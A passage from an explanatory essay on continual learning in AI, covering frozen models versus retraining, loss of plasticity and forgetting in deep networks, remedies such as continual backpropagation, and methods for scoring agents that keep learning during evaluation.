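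Sutton replies that current assistants' "weights never change". Lambert and Amodei would agree, so this is an objection only if some kinds of learning require new weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that whatever a model learns in context is lost when the conversation ends. Saved notes can partly solve this, since the model can read them next time.

Patel doubts that notes are enough. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone, each of whom plays once and leaves notes for the next. He argues that no set of notes would let a beginner play well on the first try, however long the line.

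If Patel is right, written notes cannot replace weight updates for skills like this one. But the analogy is a weaker argument against other kinds of memory. The memories in *RL²* and *LocoFormer* are numbers inside the network, which can carry information that nobody has put into words. Unlike the students, the *LocoFormer* policy has also learned a lot about walking before it controls a new robot. Memory is a more convincing substitute for weight updates when the new task is a variation on skills the agent already has than when the skill itself is new.

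### Retraining from time to time

Slow changes can often wait for the next version of a model. Suppose an agent's success rate falls by $d$ percentage points a day, the company retrains it every $T$ days, and each new version is $\ell$ days out of date when it comes into use. If retraining otherwise restores full performance, the average loss is

$$\bar L=d\left(\ell+\frac{T}{2}\right)$$

With $d=0.1$ and no delay, the average loss is about 18 points for yearly retraining and 1.5 points for monthly retraining. Switching from yearly to monthly retraining removes 92% of the loss, and continual updates could recover at most another 1.5 points. A two-week delay for data collection and testing would raise the average loss for monthly retraining to 2.9 points.

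The calculation assumes steady decline. In the building where the reward changes sides about once every hundred junctions, monthly retraining would be useless, but a small memory would be enough. A frozen agent can therefore use memory for fast changes and retraining for slow ones. Continual weight updates have the clearest advantage when a change is too fast for retraining and too complicated for memory.

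Patel told Amodei that he still hires people to pick clips from his interviews because he cannot coach a model over time as he would an employee. Retraining one shared model on everyone's feedback may not meet individual users' needs. If half the users want long summaries and half want short ones, an update can change the default length but cannot satisfy both groups unless the model also receives information about each user.

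So pooled retraining, however frequent, can fail to teach one user's model something specific. Periodic retraining could still work, because a company could retrain a separate copy for each customer overnight. The start-up Engram is developing a related approach. According to Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, it wants to put a team's knowledge directly into a model's weights.

Giving each user a separate copy of the model may be expensive. Patel estimates that a large model such as DeepSeek V3 uses hardware efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 sequences at once. One person with a private set of weights might therefore use over 100 times as much computing power per answer as someone who shares a model. Small add-on sets of weights could avoid much of this extra computation if they can hold what the model needs to learn. Otherwise, individual users have a strong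 economic reason to share a frozen model and keep their own information in its context.

### Testing before release

A frozen model is released with the same weights it had during testing. If it completes 3,000 independent test tasks without a failure, its true failure rate on such tasks is probably below 0.1%. (The usual 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$ after $n$ tasks with no failures.) If the weights then change every night, this bound applies only to the version that was tested.

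Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that testers can examine a fixed policy thoroughly and catalogue its failures before release. In her keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), Stephanie Chan notes that many techniques for evaluation and alignment (making a model behave as intended) assume a single static model. Patel adds that many proposals for regulation rely on checks between training and release, and that a model that learned every day would have no such stage. He also asks how a company would stop users from teaching a shared model something malicious. Neither Chan nor Patel concludes that models should stay frozen. Patel would replace the single check before release with monthly or quarterly inspections.

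Behdin and colleagues reply that a frozen policy degrades as the world changes. This limits how long a test result stays useful. An agent's expected score depends on both its policy and the distribution of tasks, and freezing the weights fixes only the policy. A continual learner's policy can change too, so testing has to continue during use. To test an algorithm that kept learning as it matched drivers to passengers, Lyft alternated between policies in live service and compared the results.

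Memory complicates the case for frozen weights. A model with months of notes in its context may behave quite differently from the same model with an empty context, even though its weights have not changed. The more an agent relies on memory to keep up with a continual learner, the less its operators can predict about its later behaviour from a test with an empty memory. They can return the agent to its tested state by clearing the memory, just as they could restore a continual learner's saved weights, but either way the agent loses what it has learned since the test.

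## Whether deep networks can keep learning

Ordinary deep networks tend to fail in two ways when an agent keeps learning throughout its use. In catastrophic forgetting, the network loses earlier skills when it trains on new data. In loss of plasticity, it becomes less able to learn new things after long training on changing data.

Suppose a network learns to tell cats from houses with 89% accuracy and then trains on stop signs and school buses. If it now scores 50% on cats and houses, no better than guessing, it has forgotten the first task. It is still plastic if another round of training on cats and houses brings it back to 89%, but if that training brings it only to 77%, it has lost plasticity too.

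Preventing loss of plasticity may not prevent forgetting, or vice versa. A network that is reset to new random weights before every task never loses plasticity, but it forgets everything it learned on earlier tasks. Freezing the weights prevents forgetting, but the network can then learn nothing new.

### Two thousand image tasks and a walking robot

The best-known evidence for loss of plasticity comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024). The researchers turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks with two classes each. For each task, the network made 250 passes through 1,200 training images and then classified 200 new ones. Between tasks, the researchers reset the output layer and kept all the other weights.

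The network classified up to 88% of the test images correctly in early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did no better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers. In an earlier version of the study, Sutton and colleagues reported a drop from 89% to 77%. The tasks did not become harder, so the decline must come from the network.

In another experiment the task did become harder, because the network had to distinguish five more classes of object at each stage, up to 100. Dohare and colleagues therefore compared the network with a new one trained from scratch on the same classes, much as tests of transfer use a specialist for comparison. The older network was more accurate at first, so its earlier training helped. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and at 100 classes its accuracy was 5% lower than the new network's.

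In a reinforcement learning experiment, a simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk using PPO. The friction between its feet and the floor changed every 2 million steps to a random value between 0.02 and 2, which shifted the transition dynamics during learning. The ant walked well until the first change, then did worse and worse as the changes continued.

Even with constant friction, the ant's performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every attempt. It had forgotten a good way of walking and could not learn another. Researchers typically stop such experiments at 3 million steps, when this ant was near its best.

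Part of the decline came from the optimizer, Adam, whose standard settings allow a sudden large gradient to change the weights drastically. Better settings reduced the decline but did not eliminate it.

### What changes inside the network

The learning algorithm is the same at the 2,000th task as at the first, so the cause must lie in the weights. Dohare and colleagues looked for the cause in an experiment that needed less computation, with 800 tasks. Each task used the same 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with the pixels scrambled in a new way. As the network's accuracy fell, three other changes occurred.

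Some units died, meaning that they output zero for every image. A ReLU, a standard hidden unit, passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero. If the input is negative for every image, the gradient through the unit is also zero, so the weights leading into it stop changing. At one step size (which sets how far each update moves the weights), up to a quarter of the units had died by the end.

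The remaining weights grew. Large weights can make the error much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, which slows gradient descent.

The features that the units detect also became less varied. Dohare and colleagues measured this by the effective rank of a layer. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the table of the layer's outputs, with one row per image and one column per unit, then

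$$\text{erank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big),\qquad p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If one of them accounts for 97% of the total and the others for 1% each, the effective rank is about 1.2, so the four units represent little more than one unit could. That may be enough for the current task, but it is a poor starting point for learning the next one.

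These changes probably contribute to the loss of plasticity but do not fully explain it. Dropout made the loss of plasticity worse, even though all three measures were similar with and without dropout.

### Continual backpropagation

Since a new network learns well, Dohare and colleagues try to keep part of the network new. Their algorithm, continual backpropagation, occasionally replaces a hidden unit that contributes little. It measures the usefulness of unit $i$ by a running average,

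$$u_i\leftarrow \eta\,u_i+(1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k|w_{ik}|$$

where $h_i$ is the unit's output, $w_{ik}$ is its weight to unit $k$ in the next layer, and $\eta$ is 0.99. A unit with an output of 0.5 and outgoing weights of 0.2, −0.1 and 0.3 contributes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 to the average at that step. A dead unit contributes nothing.

After each ordinary gradient update, the algorithm does the following in every hidden layer:

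1. It adds one to the age of each unit and updates the unit's usefulness.
2. It counts the units older than a maturity threshold $m$, multiplies the count by the replacement rate $\rho$ and adds the result to a running total.
3. When the total exceeds 1, it picks the least useful of these mature units. It gives the unit new random incoming weights, sets its outgoing weights, usefulness and age to zero, and subtracts 1 from the total.

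With 512 mature units and a replacement rate of 0.00001, the total grows by 0.00512 per update, so the layer replaces one unit about every 200 updates. The new unit does not disturb the network's output at first because its outgoing weights are zero. Its usefulness also starts at zero, so without the maturity threshold the algorithm might replace it before it had learned anything. The threshold was 100 updates in the ImageNet experiment and 10,000 in the ant experiment.

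Continual backpropagation prevented the decline on ImageNet over 5,000 tasks. Its final accuracy was only slightly better than that of a network starting from scratch, but on the 5,000th task it reached its best accuracy in 10 passes through the data instead of about 125. In the ant experiment, the researchers combined it with a small penalty on large weights, and the agent kept most or all of its plasticity. Without the penalty, performance depended heavily on the exact settings.

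*Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* concludes that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting plasticity requires a random component. In its ImageNet experiments, however, a network trained with a penalty on large weights kept improving for at least 5,000 tasks, although the penalty involves no randomness. The penalty was less successful elsewhere. For the walking robots, it had to be so strong that the agents learned only mediocre policies, and in one environment their performance still declined. Random replacement therefore has the better record, but it may not be the only solution.

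### Agents that return to old games

Researchers can use Atari games to observe forgetting and loss of plasticity in the same agent. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on a fixed cycle of games. The agent played each game for 20 million frames before moving to the next, and kept its weights throughout. Some experiments lasted 50 days.

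Rainbow did fairly well on its first visit to a game. On later visits to most games it learned more slowly and finished with a lower score, and eventually it stopped improving at all. Abbas and colleagues used Rainbow's first visit to each game as a baseline for what an agent could achieve by starting from scratch every time, and Rainbow fell below that baseline.

When a Rainbow agent cycled through different games, its weights changed only 20% as much on its tenth visit to Alien as on its first, although its errors were large. The weights of an agent that played only Alien still changed 75% as much as they had at first after the same amount of play. Almost every unit in the last hidden layers of the cycling agent output zero, so little of the error could affect the weights.

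Milder changes did not always cause the problem. When Abbas and colleagues switched between versions of a single game, Rainbow lost plasticity in Breakout, but in Freeway it recovered faster each time it returned to a version and exceeded its earlier scores. Most results are averages of only five runs, and Abbas and colleagues present them as showing that such failures can happen, not that they always will.

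Their remedy was to replace each ReLU with a pair of outputs, one for the input and one for its negative:

$$\text{CReLU}(x)=[\max(0,x),\ \max(0,-x)]$$

An input of −2 gives (0, 2), and an input of 3 gives (3, 0), so one of the two outputs is active for any nonzero input. This change restored Rainbow's plasticity, and it matched or exceeded its first-visit scores on later visits. But it still forgot each game between visits and had to relearn it from the beginning, and it fell further and further behind agents that had played a single game without interruption.

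### Damage that training scores do not show

A network can also keep fitting its training data well while becoming worse at generalizing. In *Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Igl, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) trained networks to classify small photographs for 2,500 passes through the data. During the first 1,000 passes, they altered the training data and gradually removed the alteration. The last 1,500 passes used the full, correct data in every case.

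| Data during the first 1,000 passes | Final training error (%) | Final test error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.17 | 14.8 |
| Random labels, redrawn after each pass | 0.19 | 16.8 |
| Fixed wrong labels | 0.20 | 19.2 |
| Small part of the data, gradually enlarged | 0.18 | 23.4 |

The training errors were practically the same, but starting with a small part of the data raised the test error by more than half, and the extra training on correct data did not undo this increase.

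Igl and colleagues suggest that a network reuses old features when they are good enough for the new data, even if better ones exist. In a further experiment, they varied how useful the early features were. Test accuracy fell markedly when the features were fairly useful, but little when they were nearly useless, apparently because the network then replaced them. Dead units cannot easily explain this, since they should do at least as much harm after training on useless data.

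These results are also relevant to tests of generalization to new levels, because even a train-once agent learns from data that changes as its policy improves. An agent that at first sees only the first few rooms of a maze is much like a network first trained on a small part of its data. Some of its generalization gap may therefore come from the order in which it gathered experience, not from having too few training levels, and freezing its weights after training would not remove that part of the gap.

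Igl and colleagues tried to reduce the problem in reinforcement learning by periodically training a new network to imitate the current agent, then replacing the agent with it. The new network learns from an already competent policy, so its data change less. This raised the average score on new levels across six Procgen games. In the game Climber, it did so without raising the training score, as expected under this explanation. The evidence is less direct than in the image experiments, though, because imitating another network can improve generalization even when the data never change.

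### Transformers and language models

Much of this evidence comes from small networks of older designs. Modern language models are transformers with layer normalization, which rescales the signals within each layer. In *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*, Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025) compared replacing whole units with replacing individual weights. Their new method measures a weight's usefulness by its size, or by its size times its gradient, and resets the least useful weights.

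Resetting weights worked better in networks with few units or with layer normalization, and the two approaches did equally well otherwise. In a transformer for images, no method was particularly successful until the researchers modified the layer normalization. Resetting weights then worked best but did not entirely solve the problem. Continual backpropagation may therefore not work as well in transformers as it did in simpler networks.

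In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained eight language models on a repeating cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens per language. The models had between 5 million and 314 million parameters. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its errors fell.

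The larger models at first became better at learning Vietnamese, probably because the other languages helped. Eventually every model became worse at it. The number of language blocks before this decline began was roughly

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. Doubling a model's size therefore delays the decline by a factor of about 1.8. Extended to a model with a billion parameters, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, and with 7 billion parameters after 9 trillion. This fits a 2025 study by Springer and others, in which billion-parameter models became harder to fine-tune after more than 2 trillion tokens of training, while models with 7 billion showed no consistent effect at 2 trillion.

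The formula marks the point where a model is best at learning Vietnamese, and the model falls below its early level only later. The 27-million-parameter model trained on 320 billion tokens before it became worse at learning Vietnamese than it had been after the first cycle. When the same model trained on all eight languages mixed together, this took 475 billion tokens, so sudden changes of language are not the only cause. The effects were also small: the largest model's early improvement was a little over 1.5%, and differences between languages often hid the later decline. The formula also provides little evidence about the largest current models, which are more than a thousand times bigger than any in the experiment.

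The suspected causes of plasticity loss fit language models poorly. In one model, more than 95% of the units in a single layer were nearly inactive, but in the model with the most severe plasticity loss, such units did not become more common after the fifth cycle. In another model, the weights shrank for twelve cycles while its ability to learn got worse. *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* argues that there are two contrasting types of plasticity loss, which might partly explain why no single sign predicts it.

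Weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero during training, may help large models keep learning. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, found that stronger weight decay in the first stage of training led to larger gains from fine-tuning. Some models overtook others that had scored higher before fine-tuning. A company that chooses a base model only by its score at the end of the first stage may therefore pick one that improves less with fine-tuning.

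How much loss of plasticity matters depends on how often a model has to learn something new. Dohare and colleagues expect little of it when a company fine-tunes a model on a few tasks. A model would take more than 160 years to reach 2,000 updates if it were updated monthly, but less than six months if it were updated every two hours. But successive batches of user data are much more alike than pairs of ImageNet classes, so plasticity might decline far more slowly.

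### Is forgetting curable?

In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Sutton called catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" with the right algorithm. He proposed giving every weight its own step size, which the network learns from experience, and having the network continually generate and test new units, as in continual backpropagation. Most step sizes would become tiny, so a new example would change only the weights that need to change.

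Sutton published a method for learning step sizes in 1992, called Incremental Delta-Bar-Delta (IDBD). It applies to a linear model that predicts a number from inputs $x_i$ with weights $w_i$. If $\delta$ is the prediction error, each update is

$$\beta_i\leftarrow\beta_i+\mu\,\delta x_i h_i,\qquad \alpha_i=e^{\beta_i},\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i+\alpha_i\,\delta x_i$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the step size of weight $i$, $\mu$ controls how fast the step sizes change, and $h_i$ is a fading record of the weight's recent changes. If the new correction $\delta x_i$ has the same sign as the recent ones, the weight has been moving too slowly and its step size grows. If the signs differ, the weight has been overshooting and its step size shrinks. For example, with $\mu=0.1$, $\delta x_i=0.4$ and $h_i=0.5$, $\beta_i$ rises by 0.02 and the step size by about 2%.

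IDBD works as intended on small problems. In one test in *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024), some of the correct weights stayed constant and others flipped. IDBD learned small step sizes for the constant weights and kept large ones for the others. *MetaOptimize* (2024) notes that Sutton derived IDBD for a class of quadratic losses, such as squared error, and that later researchers extended it. In more recent work on the linear case, *Learning to Forget* (2026) combines IDBD with weight decay.

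Tracking a changing target in a linear model is very different from preserving old skills in a deep network. A small step size also only delays forgetting. If every update pushes a weight in the same direction with a strength of 1, a step size of 0.1 moves the weight by 1 in ten updates, and a step size of 0.0001 does so in 10,000. In a cycle of ten Atari games, the agent spends 180 million frames on other games before it returns to Alien. If updates from those games consistently push a weight away from the value that works for Alien, IDBD will increase that weight's step size and speed up forgetting.

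New units could give the network somewhere else to store what it learns, but continual backpropagation does not protect the old ones. Dohare and colleagues state that its current form does not tackle forgetting. With $\eta$ at 0.99, a unit that stays inactive for 500 updates loses more than 99% of its measured usefulness. A unit that matters only in Alien could therefore be among the first to be replaced while the agent plays other games.

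Sutton's claim is best read as a forecast, because he told Sequoia Capital that he hoped to combine the two parts in the next couple of years. Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025), a summary of one of his talks, describes a design that also includes learned step sizes for every weight. Javed added that developers could not just apply the method to an existing model, because a network has to learn its step sizes along with everything else. Companies would therefore have to train new models from scratch to use the method, even if it works.

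Eliminating forgetting entirely may not be desirable either. Yueyang Liu, Benjamin Van Roy and others argue in a monograph that a system has to forget some information to keep learning, according to Rice Business Wisdom's *How Does AI Decide What Is Worth Remembering?* Sutton's own big world hypothesis suggests the same. Dohare and colleagues propose measuring a unit's usefulness over a much longer period, so that the network keeps units that were valuable in the past. That would protect the Alien units but leave less room for new games if the agent never plays Alien again.

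## How to score an agent that learns during the test

If an agent keeps learning during a test, its score depends on when the tester measures it. Suppose two agents succeed in 90% of episodes (attempts at a task) until the environment changes. Both drop to 30% and stay there, one for 10 episodes and the other for 140, before rising to 85%. Over the 150 episodes after the change, the first agent succeeds about 122 times and the second about 50 times, although their final success rates are the same.

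Real agents can end up level in this way too. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compares methods for limiting unsafe behaviour on a damaged version of the HalfCheetah runner. Two of them, CPO and PPO-Lag, finished with average rewards of 1,536 and 1,554. But CPO forgot about twice as much of what it had learned earlier, while PPO-Lag ran up more safety costs, 831 against 496. (The costs of PPO-Lag varied so much between runs that this second difference is less certain.)

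A tester needs to measure both the immediate effect of a shift and the agent's recovery from it. The immediate effect is the change in performance before the agent has learned anything from the new conditions, which is also what a test on a frozen agent measures. Recovery depends on what the agent learns afterwards.

### The shift adaptation score

Wibowo and colleagues report the immediate effect separately and combine several measures of recovery into a shift adaptation score (SAS) between 0 and 1. The tester first has to settle the following:

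- **Performance bounds**, $M_{\text{low}}$ and $M_{\text{high}}$, which rescale performance to run from 0 to 1. On a scale from −1,000 to 0, a return of −100 becomes 0.90.
- **Window lengths**, $H_{\text{pre}}$ and $H_{\text{post}}$, for the periods before and after the shift. Neither window may contain another shift.
- **A recovery target**, $Z_{\text{rec}}$, such as 0.90, which is the same for every method.
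- **The time of the shift**, $t_{\text{shift}}$. An experimenter who causes the shift knows this. Otherwise, the tester looks for a point where average performance falls by at least a chosen threshold, $\delta_{\text{detect}}$. Such a fall does not prove that the environment changed, since a continual learner can also get worse through forgetting or loss of plasticity.

If $Z_t$ is the rescaled performance at time $t$, the immediate effect is

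$$\Delta_{\text{shift}}=Z_{t_{\text{shift}}+1}-Z_{t_{\text{shift}}}$$

The score itself uses six other quantities, shown here with the values for an imaginary agent:

| Quantity | Symbol | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean performance before the shift | $Z_{\text{pre}}$ | 0.90 |
| Mean performance after the shift | $Z_{\text{post}}$ | 0.70 |
| Lowest performance after the shift | $Z_{\min}$ | 0.30 |
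| Performance at the end of the window | $Z_{\text{end}}$ | 0.85 |
| Recovery gain, $Z_{\text{end}}-Z_{\min}$ | $\Delta_{\text{rec}}$ | 0.55 |
| Recovery time as a share of the window | $T_{\text{rec}}/H_{\text{post}}$ | 1 |

Recovery time runs from the shift until the agent reaches the target after its lowest point. It is zero if performance never falls below the pre-shift mean or if performance stays at or above the target throughout. If the agent needs to recover but doesn't reach the target within the window, as in the example, the recovery time is the length of the window.

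The next step combines the means before and after the shift. If $g=1-Z_{\text{post}}$ is how far the later mean falls short of a perfect score, the combined mean is

$$Z_{\text{final}}=Z_{\text{post}}+\frac{g}{1+g}\,(Z_{\text{pre}}-Z_{\text{post}})$$

For the imaginary agent, this is 0.70 + (0.30/1.30) × 0.20, or about 0.746. The final score is

$$\text{SAS}=\frac{\sqrt{Z_{\text{final}}\,Z_{\text{end}}}}{1+\dfrac{T_{\text{rec}}}{H_{\text{post}}}\,(1-\Delta_{\text{rec}})(1-Z_{\text{end}})}$$

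The numerator is √(0.746 × 0.85), or about 0.796. The denominator, which penalizes slow recovery, is 1 + 1 × 0.45 × 0.15 = 1.0675. The score is therefore about 0.75. (It is close to the combined mean only by coincidence.)

### What the score rewards

The combined mean rises with an agent's performance before the shift. Suppose another agent has the same results after the shift but averaged only 0.50 before it. Its combined mean is 0.654 and its score is 0.70. This agent improved from 0.50 to 0.70, yet its combined mean is lower than that of an agent that fell from 0.90 to 0.70.

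Wibowo and colleagues explain that when the two means are equal, the combined value stays the same, so the score distinguishes consistently high from consistently low performance. But the mean after the shift would make that distinction without any adjustment. An operator may well care how an agent performed before the shift, but that performance is not evidence that the agent adapted.

The penalty for slow recovery can also reward a deeper crash. If the imaginary agent had fallen to 0.60 instead of 0.30, with the same means and endpoint, its recovery gain would have been 0.25 instead of 0.55. The penalty would have been larger, and the score would have been 0.72 instead of 0.75. For a robot that can damage itself, the depth of the crash might be the most important result.

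Small dips can also lower the score too much. An agent that stays at 0.40 throughout scores 0.40, because it has nothing to recover from. If it dips once to 0.39 and the target is 0.90, it counts as failing to recover and its score falls to about 0.25. Wibowo and colleagues recommend publishing the separate quantities alongside the score, which would let readers spot all of these cases.

### Five changes in a gridworld

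Wibowo and colleagues applied the score to DQN, A2C and PPO agents on a 30×30 grid with ten obstacles and one goal. The agents saw only the squares around them. Each learned for 400 episodes, with a change after episode 250, and continued learning to the end. In separate experiments, the researchers changed each of the five components of the interaction, and they repeated every experiment five times. The recovery target was a 90% success rate. The average scores were:

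| Change after episode 250 | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's view is displaced by one square in each direction | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| The obstacles start to move, one square per step | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| The agent starts on the right side instead of the bottom | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| The program rounds the network's outputs before choosing an action | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
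| Moves cost more, while the goal and obstacles matter less | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.54 |

DQN recovered best from the moving obstacles, ending with a 91% success rate. These obstacles were the most harmful change for PPO, which ended with 40%. PPO coped best with the displaced view. Only 0.04 separates the three methods under rounding, and scores varied widely between runs, so the ranking there means little. The reversal between moving obstacles and a displaced view is more convincing.

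DQN also had the highest success rate before the change, 96% compared with 81% for A2C and 73% for PPO, which raised its score. This cannot explain its lead with moving obstacles, though, because its average success rate after the change was also much higher than PPO's, 80% compared with 46%.

Learning can itself reduce performance, as it did when the rewards changed. A frozen policy would have kept reaching the goal as often as before, but DQN learned from the new rewards, and its success rate fell to 46% before recovering to 68%.

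The immediate effects in these experiments are hard to interpret because each success rate is an average over the latest 50 episodes, and a single new episode can lower it by at most 0.02. The effects all lie between −0.020 and 0.004, but values this small don't show that the changes did little harm at first. DQN's result of −0.020 for the new starting side means that it failed its first episode after the change in all five runs. A better measurement would pause learning just after the change and test the agent over many episodes.

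The averaging also affects recovery. For the first 49 episodes after the shift, the success rate still includes episodes from before it. Those earlier episodes account for about a sixth of the mean after the shift, so the agents look somewhat better than they were.

### Comparison with an agent that saw no change

After the program began to round PPO's outputs, PPO's average success rate rose from 73% to 81%. PPO was still learning, and copies without rounding improved even more, so comparing the two periods does not show whether rounding helped. Wibowo and colleagues ran these copies as a reference, but the formula for the score does not use them.

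Fujimoto, Suetterlein and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Distribution Shift on Reinforcement Learning Performance*, build such a control into their measure. In a simulator with no uncontrolled randomness, two copies of an agent with the same random seed behave identically until the experimenter changes the environment of one of them. The cumulative impact of the change is then

$$I=\sum_{t>t_{\text{shift}}}\big[X_{\text{shift}}(t)-X_{\text{control}}(t)\big]$$

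where $X(t)$ is the performance in episode $t$. If the two agents at the start of this section had controls that kept succeeding 90% of the time, the fast one lost 13 successes and the slow one about 85.

Fujimoto and colleagues tested A2C and PPO agents that others had trained on Atari games. Halfway through each test, the researchers began altering the images to mislead the agents. In Qbert and Space Invaders, the strongest alterations lowered PPO's score much more than A2C's. When the alterations came at random times instead, forecasts of future performance tended to favour PPO, although the difference was clear only in Pong. PPO had scored higher than A2C on unaltered images, so its score had further to fall, and it could do better between attacks. As with the generalization gap, a researcher should report the level of performance as well as the drop.

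These forecasts are meant for cases where nobody controls when a shift occurs. A standard forecasting method extends the recent trend over another 100 episodes and gives a range of likely results. This suits the paper's agents, which did not learn during the test. For a continual learner, a forecast made during a dip could miss the recovery. A control for such an agent also has to keep learning. If the environment has real randomness, the comparison has to use averages over many runs.

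### Old tasks, new tasks and the whole lifetime

When an agent learns a sequence of tasks, its score on the current task does not reveal what has happened to the others. Powers, Xing and colleagues (2021), in *CORA*, therefore pause learning at regular intervals and test the agent on every task in the sequence. They call this continual evaluation. From the results, they calculate how training on task $j$ affects an earlier or later task $i$. If $r_{i,j}$ is the return on task $i$ just after training on task $j$, and $r_i^{\max}$ is the highest return on task $i$ during the run, then

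$$\text{forgetting}_{i,j}=\frac{r_{i,j-1}-r_{i,j}}{|r_i^{\max}|}\ \ (i<j),\qquad \text{transfer}_{i,j}=\frac{r_{i,j}-r_{i,j-1}}{|r_i^{\max}|}\ \ (i>j)$$

If an agent's return on one game falls from 80 to 50 while it trains on the next, and its highest return was 100, the forgetting is (80 − 50) / 100 = 0.3. A negative value means the new training improved performance on the first game.

An agent can also score low on forgetting because it has learned little. Powers and colleagues tested CLEAR, which replays stored experience during later training, on a sequence of 15 tasks from the dungeon game MiniHack. CLEAR's average forgetting was low, but it struggled to learn the later tasks.

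Their transfer measure has a different limitation, because it tests the agent on a task before any training on that task. It would therefore miss a benefit that appears only with further training, like that of the graph problems in Lin and colleagues' experiments. *Continual World* (2021) instead compares the agent's whole learning curve with that of a new agent trained only on the same task:

$$\text{forward transfer}=\frac{A-A_{\text{new}}}{1-A_{\text{new}}}$$

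Here $A$ is the average success rate while the agent trains on the task, and $A_{\text{new}}$ is the same average for the new agent. If these are 0.6 and 0.5, forward transfer is 0.2. Powers and colleagues avoided this kind of comparison because training the extra agents roughly doubles the computation.

Forgetting and forward transfer can point in opposite directions. Tomilin, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *COOM*, compared several methods on sequences of tasks built in the game Doom. These are averages over five sequences:

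| Method | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| EWC, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for old tasks | 0.00 | −0.43 |
| PackNet, which reserves part of the network for each task | 0.01 | 0.13 |

EWC and PackNet look equally good if forgetting is the only measure. But EWC learned new tasks much more slowly than an agent starting from scratch, while PackNet learned them faster.

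A simpler measure is the average reward over the agent's lifetime, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}R_t$. It counts every loss when it happens, including reward lost to exploration, and the tester doesn't need to know when the environment changed. However, *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that rewards may differ between tasks. One task with large rewards can then dominate the average unless the tester rescales the rewards.

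A lifetime average also hides whether performance is rising or falling. Fujimoto and colleagues describe three imaginary agents that all have an average return of 10 as conditions get worse. One stays steady, one declines slowly, and one starts highest but ends lowest. The steady agent is clearly the best choice for a job that lasts longer than the test, but an evaluator who saw only the averages would have no reason to prefer it. A plot of performance over time would show the difference.

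### Tuning on the future

Before training starts, researchers have to choose settings such as the step size and the amount of exploration. They usually try many combinations over the agent's whole lifetime, pick the best and report its performance. Mesbahi, Mohammad Panahi and colleagues (2024), in *K-percent Evaluation for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is inappropriate for continual learning. Researchers who do this have already seen every change the agent will face and can choose settings that suit those changes. A good score may reflect their knowledge of the future more than the agent's ability to adapt.

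The search for good settings can be very large. For one DQN experiment, Mesbahi and colleagues list ranges for seven settings, which give 960 combinations. Trying each one over a full lifetime would take at least 960 lifetimes before the one that is scored. An engineer can run that many in a simulator, but not at a water treatment plant.

One proposal is to tune the agent's settings on only the first $k$ percent of its lifetime. If the agent will run for $n$ steps, the designer tries each combination of settings for $\lfloor 0.01kn\rfloor$ steps, chooses one, and then runs the agent for all $n$ steps without changing them.

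In one test, DQN moved a paddle to catch falling objects, and two entries in its observation swapped places every 10,000 steps. Its lifetime was 10 million steps, so tuning on 1% of it covered 100,000 steps and ten swaps. This tuning chose a step size of 0.001, ten times the one chosen by tuning over the whole lifetime. With the settings from the short trial, DQN learned quickly at first and then collapsed.

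DQN also collapsed in a pole-balancing task where the environment never changed, so part of the problem is that short trials favour settings that learn fast, even if they don't work for long. A designer who expected a long lifetime might have chosen a smaller step size. The test measures both the learning algorithm and the method of choosing its settings, so a poor result does not prove that the algorithm could not have worked with other settings.

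Limited tuning can reveal differences that lifetime tuning hides. *Lifetime Tuning Is Incompatible with Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a later version of the same work, reports that all the algorithms succeeded equally when the researchers tuned them over the whole lifetime. When tuning covered only a fraction of it, recent algorithms designed for continual learning did better than standard ones, though which of them was best depended on the task. In the 2024 experiments, layer normalization did consistently well at balancing the pole but failed in a gridworld with changing rewards.

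*Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) cites more than 8,000 experiments by Cha and Cho, who found that tuning and testing methods in the same scenario greatly overstated how well they could learn continually. But settings from one scenario may not work in another. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), settings that worked for perpendicular and diagonal parking did not work for parallel parking, which needed different learning rates and longer training.

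How long the tuning period should be is unclear for an agent meant to run indefinitely. *The Cell Must Go On* (2025), which introduces a continual version of the game Agar.io, uses settings tuned on a shorter version instead of tuning on the full game. The standard algorithms DQN, PPO and SAC all failed to learn an effective policy for the full game in 160 million frames. The borrowed settings may have contributed to that failure, so the result doesn't show how well these algorithms could do with better ones.

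### When tasks repeat

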